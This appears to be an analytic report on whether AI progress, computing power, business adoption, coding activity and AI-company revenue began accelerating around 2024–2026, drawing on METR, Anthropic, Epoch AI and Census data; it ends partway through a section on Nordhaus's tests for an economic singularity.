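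Anthropic's other measures show that its staff rely heavily on AI, but each measures the pace of progress only indirectly. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies at least a doubling of researchers' effective output if a line of code is worth as much as before 2025. Some of his colleagues disagree. If AI-written code is wordier, or if easier coding leads people to write programs they would once have skipped, eight times the code represents a much smaller gain.

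In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people still supervised the work. Anthropic wrote in its June essay *When AI builds itself* that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but was much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. The share of AI-led work can therefore rise quickly while people still make the most important decisions.

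Staff surveys give the most dramatic figures. In the spring, 130 employees estimated in an informal poll how much Mythos Preview raised their productivity compared with having no AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about 4x. By October, users of the strongest internal model reported about 12x. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. People gave them quickly, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company as much, since experiments still need computing power and time.

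Analysts disagree about how much higher productivity speeds up AI progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a true fourfold speed-up of labour would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, though he doubted that the fourfold figure was real. Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times what its staff had reported.

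The two estimates are easier to compare if progress rises as a fixed power of productivity:

pace multiplier = (productivity multiplier)ᵉ

Greenblatt's figures imply an exponent e of about 0.40, and Anthropic's imply about 0.19.

| Productivity gain | Pace with Greenblatt's exponent | Pace with Anthropic's exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.75 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 times | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |
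| 40 times | 4.4 times | 2 times |

METR's 1.9 lies between the two results for a twelvefold gain, but this only weakly supports either exponent. The survey compares work with AI to work without it, whereas METR compares the past year with a period when Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI. The survey answers may also be several times too high. They are consistent with AI having caused either a doubling or much less.

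### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for when AI-assisted research doubles progress. By the time it reaches this threshold, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring activity inside its own AI development more thoroughly.

The threshold concerns AI's effect on the pace of progress, so a slope ratio of 2 is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet it. On METR's central figures, the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI caused 80% of the increase, or 0.72. If causes add up, the pace without that contribution would have been 1.18, so the additional AI help since October 2025 made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Including the help AI already gave before October 2025 would raise that figure. The same data could therefore put a company below 2 when compared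 with October 2025 levels of AI help and above 2 when compared with no AI help.

Anthropic's assessments moved steadily towards the threshold in 2026. In April it estimated that AI had less than doubled the pace of overall progress. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), it said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that the pace had doubled. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

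On 5 November, alongside its own assessment, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. After comparing the public report with a private version and other internal data, METR concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, read it alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

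Anthropic's legal filings changed within days. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Zinner quotes an amended prospectus warning that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. The next amendment contained the determination of 10 November. A company that expects to meet a threshold soon has good reason to act before the data can prove it has. But Anthropic based the determination partly on models it had yet to build, so an analyst who used 10 November as a breakpoint would be using the date of a forecast, not an estimate of when the pace doubled.

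Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In the statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its pace, including where it stood against the policy, "in the coming weeks". It does not appear to have done so by the end of November.

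## Has the growth of computing power changed pace?

The growth of training compute changed most around 2010, when the doubling time fell from nearly two years to about six months. Since 2020, training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. Growth in AI chip sales slowed after 2023, so the supply of computing power was growing more slowly when capability began to improve faster in 2024. Neither chip sales nor the size of data centres shows a clear new change in growth rate in late 2025, and public estimates of training compute end just before then.

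### OpenAI's break at 2012

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. The analysis covered 15 well-known systems. Where possible, the researchers counted the arithmetic operations used in training. Otherwise they multiplied chip speed by training time, assuming that the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, the two methods agreed to within 10%.

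In 2019, OpenAI extended its data on training compute back to 1959. Compute for the older systems had doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at about that rate. This put the break at about 2012, which is also where the two sets of data meet. The original set began with AlexNet and was weighted towards systems that used a lot of compute for their time, while OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude in the older estimates. Joining the two sets could move the date by a year or two, but it can't explain a sevenfold change in the doubling time.

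Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows more than elevenfold a year. Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. If OpenAI's trend had continued, GPT-3 would have used more than 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

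### Three eras from 123 models

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone models and divided their history into three eras.

| Models | Period | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| Regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Large-scale | September 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

The compute data don't show whether the deep learning era began in 2010 or 2012. Compute doubled every 5.6 months if the era is dated from 2010, and every 5.7 months if it is dated from 2012. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 because researchers by then commonly trained models on graphics chips, and a few deep neural networks were already performing very well.

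The third era depends more heavily on how the models were sorted. "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" first picked out the unusually large ones by eye, then set a threshold that reproduced that choice. The threshold was 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of models published at around the same time. Lowering it to 0.54 increased the large-scale group from 20 models to 32 but lengthened its doubling time only from 10.3 months to 11.6. The growth rate is therefore fairly robust, but this does not show that the large models form a distinct group, since any such threshold will separate out a high group. The threshold was also applied only to models from about 2016 onwards, so it could not have revealed an earlier start. A separate rule removed five models with unusually low compute, but no matching rule removed the high ones.

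Treating all the models as a single group gives a doubling time of 5.3 months from 2010 to 2016 and 6.7 months from 2016 to 2022, with widely overlapping intervals. The data therefore fit either a slight slowdown or an unchanged main trend with a new group of much larger models above it. Sevilla and colleagues favoured the second reading but were not confident in the distinction.

They also came close to reproducing OpenAI's result. Between AlexNet and AlphaZero, a game-playing program from December 2017, compute in their data doubled every 3.7 months. From AlphaZero to February 2022, it doubled every 4.5 months. Over the whole period, the doubling time was 5.7 months, longer than in either part, because the two trend lines don't meet. The first ends at about 10²¹ operations, and the second starts at about a twentieth of that. DeepMind's Go-playing programs had created a peak at the end of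 OpenAI's data.

### From a new era to a slowdown

In 2024, Epoch AI revisited the question with three times as many compute estimates. Across all notable models, compute grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, and no trend with a break fit the data reliably better than steady exponential growth.

To select the largest models, Epoch AI replaced the threshold with a simpler rule that kept every model ranked among the ten largest at its release. Growth in computing power for this group slowed around 2018. The estimated date and later growth rate depend on whether the fit includes two versions of AlphaGo and whether it allows a jump in the trend.

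| | Lines have to meet | Jump allowed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo versions included | January 2018, then 3.3-fold a year | June 2018, then 4.4-fold a year |
| AlphaGo versions excluded | January 2018, then 4.2-fold a year | August 2018, then 4.8-fold a year |

A jump scores better on the BIC when the AlphaGo versions are included, but a bend scores slightly better without them. Epoch AI excluded them because most of their compute went into simulating games, and settled on the 4.2-fold rate. The interval for the date of that break runs from October 2016 to August 2019.

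Compute for the ten largest language models grew about tenfold a year on average between June 2017 and May 2024, but only about fivefold a year from around mid-2020. Language models had started small, and their growth slowed once they caught up with the largest models of other kinds. An analyst who looked only at language models would therefore find a slowdown in 2020 that did not occur in the field as a whole.

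Of the changes between the three eras, only the one around 2010 is still well supported. Even that change may have been gradual, since Epoch AI notes that the longer record could also fit smooth acceleration.

### The series in 2026

| Series | Period | Growth per year | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | 2020 to mid-2025 | 5-fold | Steady |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2023, then from 2024 | About 6-fold, then 2.5-fold | Slowdown |
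| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | From August 2024 | 3.3-fold | Steady, in large steps |
| Power needs of leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to 2025 | 2-fold | Steady |
| Capital spending of the largest technology firms | March 2023 to early 2026 | About 1.6-fold on average | Not established |

The fivefold growth rate for training compute comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, and has an interval of 4 to 6. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found similar growth rates using the top 5, 10 or 15 models.

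The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 25 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, or about fourfold growth a year. There appear to be no public compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. METR saw Anthropic's records and ruled out faster compute growth as the cause of the company's acceleration, but outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence. Todd inferred from Mythos Preview's higher price that it might be about five times larger than its predecessors. Even if that is right, size alone doesn't determine training compute, which also depends on how much data the model processed.

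Epoch AI measures the computing power of chips in H100 equivalents, relative to Nvidia's H100 processor. Growth slowed after 2023, following a surge in orders after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

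A change of pace shows up later in the installed stock of chips than in sales. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. Ignoring retired chips, these figures imply that the stock nearly quadrupled in 2024. Its growth was still slowing in 2025 because the surge of 2023 had pushed the stock's growth rate above that of new installations.

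The extra chips of 2023 could have helped produce the better models of 2024. But training compute for the largest models stayed on its old trend, so any help must have come through experiments, later stages of training or serving users.

**Data centres.** According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose from 80,000 H100 equivalents that month to 300,000 in June 2025 and 760,000 in May 2026. Growth then seemed to be slowing, as the doubling time had lengthened from about 5.5 months to more than eight. By November, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had reached 1.5 million, which brought the doubling time since June 2025 back to about seven months. A single site can therefore make an apparent change of pace appear or disappear.

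*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months. The doubling time is seven months in Epoch AI's newer series, but this may not be a real acceleration, because that series covers whole data centres and the paper covers supercomputers. Power needs grew more slowly than performance, doubling each year, because newer chips do more work per watt. The largest sites now draw nearly a gigawatt.

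**Spending.** Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that capital spending by the largest technology firms had quadrupled since GPT-4's release. Comparing two dates can't show whether spending grew steadily or changed pace in between. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. That would affect how long they can keep expanding without borrowing or drawing on savings, but it would not be a trend break.

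Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate spending on the use of AI chips, whether companies own or rent them. Their US estimate, which relies on electricity projections, grew by 145% in 2024 and 142% in 2025, which looks steady. Their alternative estimate, based on worldwide chip sales, grew by 291% and then 166%. Because the two estimates differ in both method and region, the apparent slowdown in the second may come from either or both.

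### Why compute is an ambiguous marker

Computing power can grow well before capability does. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so much of the capacity that opened in 2026 resulted from decisions made around 2024. A construction boom shows that companies expected to need more computing power, but they may have been wrong.

Reported totals also combine training with serving users. If a company doubles its capacity while the share it uses for training falls from a half to a quarter, its training compute stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 2024 compute spending included $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users and about $2 billion for research. Few such breakdowns exist, so Korinek and McKelvey had to assume that the industry divides its computing power about equally between serving users and developing models.

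A data series that tracks final training runs can show a fall in compute even when a company's total spending on compute is rising. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. OpenAI had put more emphasis on post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. Its total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

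Better algorithms can raise capability without any change in compute. Korinek and McKelvey use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year, so the same hardware achieves about three times as much. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, this makes effective compute grow 15-fold a year. If algorithms began improving ninefold a year instead, effective compute would grow 45-fold. That is 40% faster on a logarithmic scale, but the chart of training compute would still be a straight line. A take-off driven by AI research could begin this way without being visible in compute data alone.

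### The price of renting a chip

Rental prices respond to demand much faster than construction does. Todd argues that if AI systems could do the work of office staff, companies would bid up the price of chips towards the value of that work. He estimates that an H100 rents for about $2 an hour and can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. A typical American office worker costs about $50 an hour, so the price could rise a lot if AI workers had similar ability.

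The price of computing power has historically fallen by about 30% a year as chips have become more efficient. In spring 2026, Todd reported that it had risen by about 30% over four months. On the old trend, it would have fallen by about 11% in that time, so it ended up about 46% above the trend.

Either higher demand for AI or a shortage of chips could have caused this. A shortage should slow the growth of chip sales and higher demand should not, but any recent slowdown in sales is too uncertain to distinguish the two. Todd also suggested that the rise might be a blip caused by the popularity of Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork, tools that carry out programming and office tasks.

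Todd's figures end in spring 2026, so they can't show whether the rise lasted. If the price kept rising after Rubin chips became widely available, that would be better evidence of growing demand, because the new supply should otherwise have pushed it down.

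## When did adoption and revenue turn upward?

American firms' use of AI began rising faster sometime between August 2024 and early 2025, and public coding activity left its earlier trend around the start of 2025. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, and faster still in early 2026. The largest jump in the official adoption figures, in November 2025, came from a new survey question.

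### Growth along an S-curve

On the logistic curve, the S-shaped path that new technologies often follow, the share of adopters p grows at

dp/dt = k·p·(1 − p)

where k is constant and 1 − p is the share of people who have yet to adopt. The gain is largest when half the population has adopted. At 5% adoption it is 0.0475k a year, and at 25% it is 0.1875k, so a technology that spreads at an unchanged pace gains four times as many percentage points a year at 25% as it did at 5%. On a linear chart this looks like a take-off, but on the logit scale the curve is still a straight line, with slope k.

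The plain logit assumes that everyone could eventually adopt. If only half of all firms will ever have a use for AI, steady adoption will seem to slow by about two-thirds on the logit scale as the share using AI rises from 5% to 40%. Nobody knows the ceiling for AI, so an apparent slowdown is hard to interpret and may even hide an acceleration. If adoption appears to accelerate, however, a low ceiling can't be the cause.

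User counts are still far from any ceiling. OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. The first doubling took about ten months, the second about six, and the third about seven and a half. If OpenAI's own rounded figures are accurate enough to compare, growth sped up around the end of 2024 and then slowed slightly.

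### The Census question of November 2025

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. From September 2023, it asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group. In November 2025, the bureau broadened the question to AI use "in any of its business functions", and the share jumped to 17.3%. It was about 18% at the end of the year.

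The old series ends in early October and the new one begins in mid-November. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* explains that a government shutdown stopped data collection in between. Adoption had been growing by about 4.4 percentage points a year, so six weeks at that rate would account for half a point of the increase. The other seven points or so are a level shift caused by the new wording. A firm that used a chatbot only for its accounts or advertising could answer no in September and yes in November without changing how it used AI.

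Differences between industries support this explanation. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found that reported use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. A consultancy that uses AI probably uses it to produce what it sells, which the old question already covered, but a factory may use AI in the office long before it does on the production line, and the old question would have missed that use.

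These differences also make the two series hard to join. Multiplying the old national figures by 1.7 would remove the jump in the total, but that multiplier is too high for professional services and too low for manufacturing. If the mix of adopting firms changed over time, the right multiplier for the total would have changed too.

### An earlier break in the old series

In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg avoided this problem by using only responses to the old wording. He fitted two lines that had to meet, with at least ten observations on each side of the meeting point, and chose the meeting date that gave the lowest BIC. The slope rose from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around 25 August 2024. He calls the result exploratory because successive survey readings are correlated and he searched many dates.

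The S-curve accounts for part of that increase. Adoption averaged roughly 5% before the break and 8% after it, and a steady logistic curve rises faster at the higher level. Converting both slopes to the logit scale reduces their ratio from 3.7 to about 2.3, which is still a large increase.

Goldschlag dates the change to early 2025, using the same survey. He noticed that the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months began to climb in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old trend until about the start of 2025, when it accelerated as the firms had predicted. Poleg's date may be too early, because his method required the two trend lines to meet.

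A change in the sample may also have affected the August date. The Census Bureau selects a new set of businesses every year, and one sample began on 12 August 2024, 13 days before Poleg's breakpoint. If the new firms used AI slightly more, the series would have jumped, and a continuous fit would have shown the jump as part of a bend. But a new sample can't explain why adoption kept rising quickly for most of the following year, so the slope change itself is probably real.

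The next sample began on 14 July 2025. Soon afterwards, a chart by the investment firm Apollo appeared to show AI use falling among large companies, from about 14% to 12%. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) updated the chart in November 2026. Use among firms with at least 250 employees, as measured by the broader question, had risen from around 30% in February 2026 to around 40% in October, so the decline of summer 2025 did not last.

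### Since the broader question

*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, from the consultancy Kent Applied, reproduces the national readings since November 2025. The table shows some of these readings, each dated by the last day of the two-week period firms were asked about.

| Period ending | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| 11 January 2026 | 18.2% |
| 8 March 2026 | 18.9% |
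| 3 May 2026 | 19.5% |
| 12 July 2026 | 21.5% |
| 6 September 2026 | 23.8% |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| 18 October 2026, after second rewording | 24.2% |
| 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |

AI adoption in the first half of 2026 roughly matched what firms had predicted. According to TechInformed's report on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, just over 20% of firms expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. If new models released around December 2025 changed how quickly ordinary businesses adopted AI, the effect was too small to move adoption far from this forecast, which firms had largely made before trying the models.

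Growth then seemed to double. A line through the readings up to 12 July rises by 6.7 points a year, and a line through the readings from then until 4 October rises by 13.7. The S-curve accounts for little of this increase, because the later slope is still about 1.8 times the earlier one on the logit scale. But the later line has only seven readings, and the bureau was due to replace its sample at the end of July. Even under the old sample, consecutive readings had differed by as much as 1.4 points. A few more months of data could have shown whether adoption sped up in the summer of 2026, but by then the survey question had changed again.

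In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence". From 19 October, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", and gave them a longer list of examples. The share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. Measured adoption therefore fell or rose slightly depending on whether the "do not know" answers are counted, and neither result is good evidence of a change in behaviour.

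### Why other surveys give higher figures

Surveys of American AI adoption around the end of 2025 gave figures from 18% to 78%. Most of the difference comes from who or what they count. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, so a survey that counts every firm equally mainly measures small businesses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses a special Census supplement, found that 18% of firms used AI and that these firms had 32% of employment.

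The 78% comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives and is also weighted by employment. A survey of individuals found that 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* put the share at 46.6% of businesses in the company's own spending records.

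An analyst can date a break in adoption from a survey that misstates its level, as long as the error stays constant. But few of these surveys go back far enough. The survey of individuals began in August 2024, close to when adoption by firms was speeding up, so there is almost no earlier trend for comparison. In that survey, the share of workers using generative AI rose by 9.7 percentage points in the year to November 2025, with the strongest growth in the final quarter.

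By contrast, adoption growth slowed in a Goldman Sachs survey of small-business owners. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) puts the share using AI at 56% in 2024, 77% in 2025 and 86% in 2026, a slowdown on the logit scale as well as in percentage points. The owners had all attended a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they may have adopted AI earlier than most and have less room to speed up.

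These shares don't measure how much people use AI. Only 12% of American workers had used generative AI every day in the week before the November 2025 survey. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' study averaged 1.5 hours of AI use a week. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) also concludes that use remained shallow even where adoption was broad.

### Words that spread after ChatGPT

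Researchers can detect AI use from written text, without a survey. Language models use certain words more often than people do, so researchers can look for the date when those words became unusually common.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, counted words in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict the share of abstracts that would contain it in 2024, then compared the prediction with the actual share. "Delves" appeared more than 25 times as often as predicted. The words with the largest excess in 2024 were mostly verbs and adjectives that had little to do with the subject of the research, whereas during the pandemic they had been mostly nouns for new subjects, such as "coronavirus".

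The researchers combined several such words and estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. The true share could be higher, because AI-assisted abstracts may contain none of the marker words.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Increasing Use of LLMs in Scientific Papers*, estimated the share of AI-generated sentences in new papers. They compared the vocabulary of human writing from before ChatGPT with that of AI-generated text, then calculated which mixture of the two best matched the new papers. For example, if a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 6% of AI sentences and 2% of new sentences, the AI share is (2 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 20%. The real method uses many words at once. Across 950,965 papers from January 2020 to February 2024, the estimated share reached 17.5% in computer science but at most 6.3% in mathematics and the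 Nature journals.

In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Liang, Zhang and colleagues applied the same approach outside science, to consumer complaints, job advertisements and press releases from January 2022 to September 2024. AI use surged after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By late 2024, roughly 18% of the text of financial complaints and up to 24% of the text of corporate press releases was AI-assisted, but growth seemed to have levelled off.

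The start of the surge is better established than its end, because the researchers had years of text from before ChatGPT as a baseline and no earlier event had changed ordinary vocabulary in this way. The plateau might mean that most people willing to use AI for these tasks already did, that newer models wrote less distinctively, or that people had learned to delete words such as "delve". Anyone extending these series to look for a break in 2025 would have to recalibrate the method for the newer models.

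### Did coding agents take a step in December 2025?

Many programmers say that coding agents, AI systems that write and edit programs with little supervision, became much more useful with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, released in November and December 2025. If so, software output should have started rising faster soon afterwards.

The clearest break in public coding data came almost a year earlier. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) counts activity on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. New public projects and merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a project has accepted) each rose along a roughly straight line from 2019 to 2024, then climbed well above it from around early 2025. This isn't just the apparent bend in an exponential curve, which grows at a constant percentage rate, because the percentage growth rate of a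 quantity rising in a straight line falls over time.

The date fits the arrival of coding agents, which *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) places in the first half of 2025. By early 2026, Claude Code alone had signed or written more than 5% of public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes). That is probably an undercount, since programmers often save an agent's work under their own names.

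Apple's App Store shows a similar change. Developers released roughly 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 until early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Releases on Google's Android store fell to 42,000 a month by January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser were already increasing in 2024, before most agents existed. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, shows no acceleration.

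The evidence for another step in December is weaker. The number of new iPhone apps grew faster at the start of 2026. Demirer and colleagues also cite a study of the programming tool Cursor, where users sent agents 44% more messages per week after the two models came out, mostly for complex tasks. That shows heavier use of one product, but not whether its users finished more software.

In *Agentic Very Much*, Vaughan (2026) reports that a follow-up to Robbes and colleagues' study found that agent use in new GitHub projects had more than doubled in six months. This could have happened without a sudden jump in December. Agent use had grown from almost none to a significant level within the previous year, so a further doubling in six months doesn't require faster growth than before.

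Demirer and colleagues draw their trend lines with three-month averages, which make a sudden change in December hard to see. Their app data also end in spring 2026, so they have few readings from after the new models came out. Unsmoothed weekly counts would give a better test, although the Christmas holidays would still distort them.

The measured effect also depends on which output is counted. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared each adopter of an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete lines of code to agents that work on their own.

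| Measure of output | Multiple of earlier output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. People still have to review, test and publish the code, so extra code can pile up before any of these steps. The figure for releases excludes the newest agents, which can't publish releases themselves, but releases also rose less than commits for the earlier tools alone.

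Commit counts show a large upward break in early 2025, but downloads and ratings of new apps show none. iPhone apps released in 2025 received about as many ratings in total during their first three months as those from 2024, even though there were many more new apps in 2025. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

### Revenue, and growth that comes from adding companies together

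Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He estimated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, growth in early 2026 was 1.8 times as fast as in 2024.

A total can accelerate like this even if no company does. OpenAI's run rate rose from about $6 billion at the end of 2024 to $20 billion at the end of 2025, and Anthropic's rose from about $1 billion to $9 billion. These are unaudited figures from the companies and the press. The table shows what would happen if each company kept growing at its 2025 rate, which was a factor of 3.3 for OpenAI and 9 for Anthropic.

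| End of year | OpenAI, $ billion | Anthropic, $ billion | Total, $ billion | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | 1 | 7 | |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 29 | 4.1-fold |
| 2026, if both factors hold | 67 | 81 | 148 | 5.1-fold |
| 2027, if both factors hold | 222 | 729 | 951 | 6.4-fold |

The total's growth factor is the average of the two companies' factors, weighted by their revenue at the start of the year. Anthropic's share of the total rose from 14% at the start of 2025 to 31% a year later, so its faster growth counted for more (a composition effect). In this example, Anthropic's share follows a logistic curve, and the total's growth rate rises fastest when the two companies are the same size, in about October 2026. A breakpoint search might pick a date near then, even though neither company's growth rate would have changed.

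The composition effect explains only part of the acceleration in Todd's figures. Applying the same constant growth factors to earlier years gives total growth of 3.7-fold in 2024, 4.1-fold in 2025 and 5.1-fold in 2026. Todd's figures for those years rise much more steeply, from 3.2 to 4.7 to 8. His totals may cover slightly different companies and dates, but his 2026 figure in particular implies that at least one company's growth sped up.

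Anthropic's revenue turned upward in the first three months of 2026. Todd reports that it tripled in that quarter, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold. He doubted that this growth could last, because Anthropic wouldn't have enough computing power to serve the demand. He also expected it to slow if it had come from taking customers from OpenAI.

Later figures suggest that growth slowed but stayed above the old rate. In August 2026, Reuters cited one unnamed source who put Anthropic's revenue run rate above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). If the run rate had reached $27 billion by the end of March, it grew about 2.4-fold in the next four months, or 14-fold annualised.

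The Business Times, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026), put OpenAI at over $40 billion in August. Seven months of growth at their 2025 rates would have brought OpenAI to about $40 billion and Anthropic to about $32 billion. OpenAI was close to its old trend, while Anthropic had twice the revenue its trend implied. Total revenue growth accelerated both because Anthropic's own growth sped up and because its share of the total rose.

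*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, published by Axios on 29 September and based on unnamed sources, suggests that OpenAI's growth may have accelerated too. On its 2025 trend, the company would have reached only about $49 billion by then. Going from just over $40 billion to nearly $70 billion in under seven weeks would match Anthropic's pace in its first quarter. The two reports may instead define revenue differently, for example if one counts contracts that customers have signed but not yet paid for. OpenAI hadn't confirmed the higher figure, so it is too uncertain to use for dating an acceleration at OpenAI.

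## Has economic output left its old trend?

By November 2026, American output and productivity had not clearly left their old trends. Output per hour has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but the improvement began before ChatGPT, and growth over the latest year was no faster than the average since 2019. Some other series have moved in the direction an AI-driven economy would require, often by continuing existing trends.

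### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), start from the observation that cheap computing doesn't automatically make an economy grow faster. Production also needs labour, energy and materials, so the effect depends on how easily information can replace them.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is below 1, firms spend a shrinking share of their budgets on computing as it gets cheaper, and the scarce inputs hold growth back. If it is above 1, computing takes a growing share. Nordhaus's model gives the growth of output as

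g(Y) = α[g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α)g(L)

Here g is a growth rate, Y is output, K is capital, A is the productivity that technology gives each unit of capital, and L is labour. The weight α is capital's share of income. As α rises, output growth depends more on capital, the fast-growing input. Some output becomes new capital, so faster output growth makes capital grow faster too. Output growth therefore speeds up even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

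In Nordhaus's simulation, technology makes capital 10% more productive each year, labour is constant and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. He defines the singularity as growth of more than 20% a year, which the simulated economy reaches when capital's share of income passes 80%.

The timing depends heavily on the elasticity σ. In the standard formula, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. Raising capital's share from 40% to 80% multiplies that ratio by six, which takes 7,776 times as much effective capital per worker if σ is 1.25 and 36 times as much if σ is 2.

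| Test | Reasoning | Nordhaus's finding |
|---|---|---|
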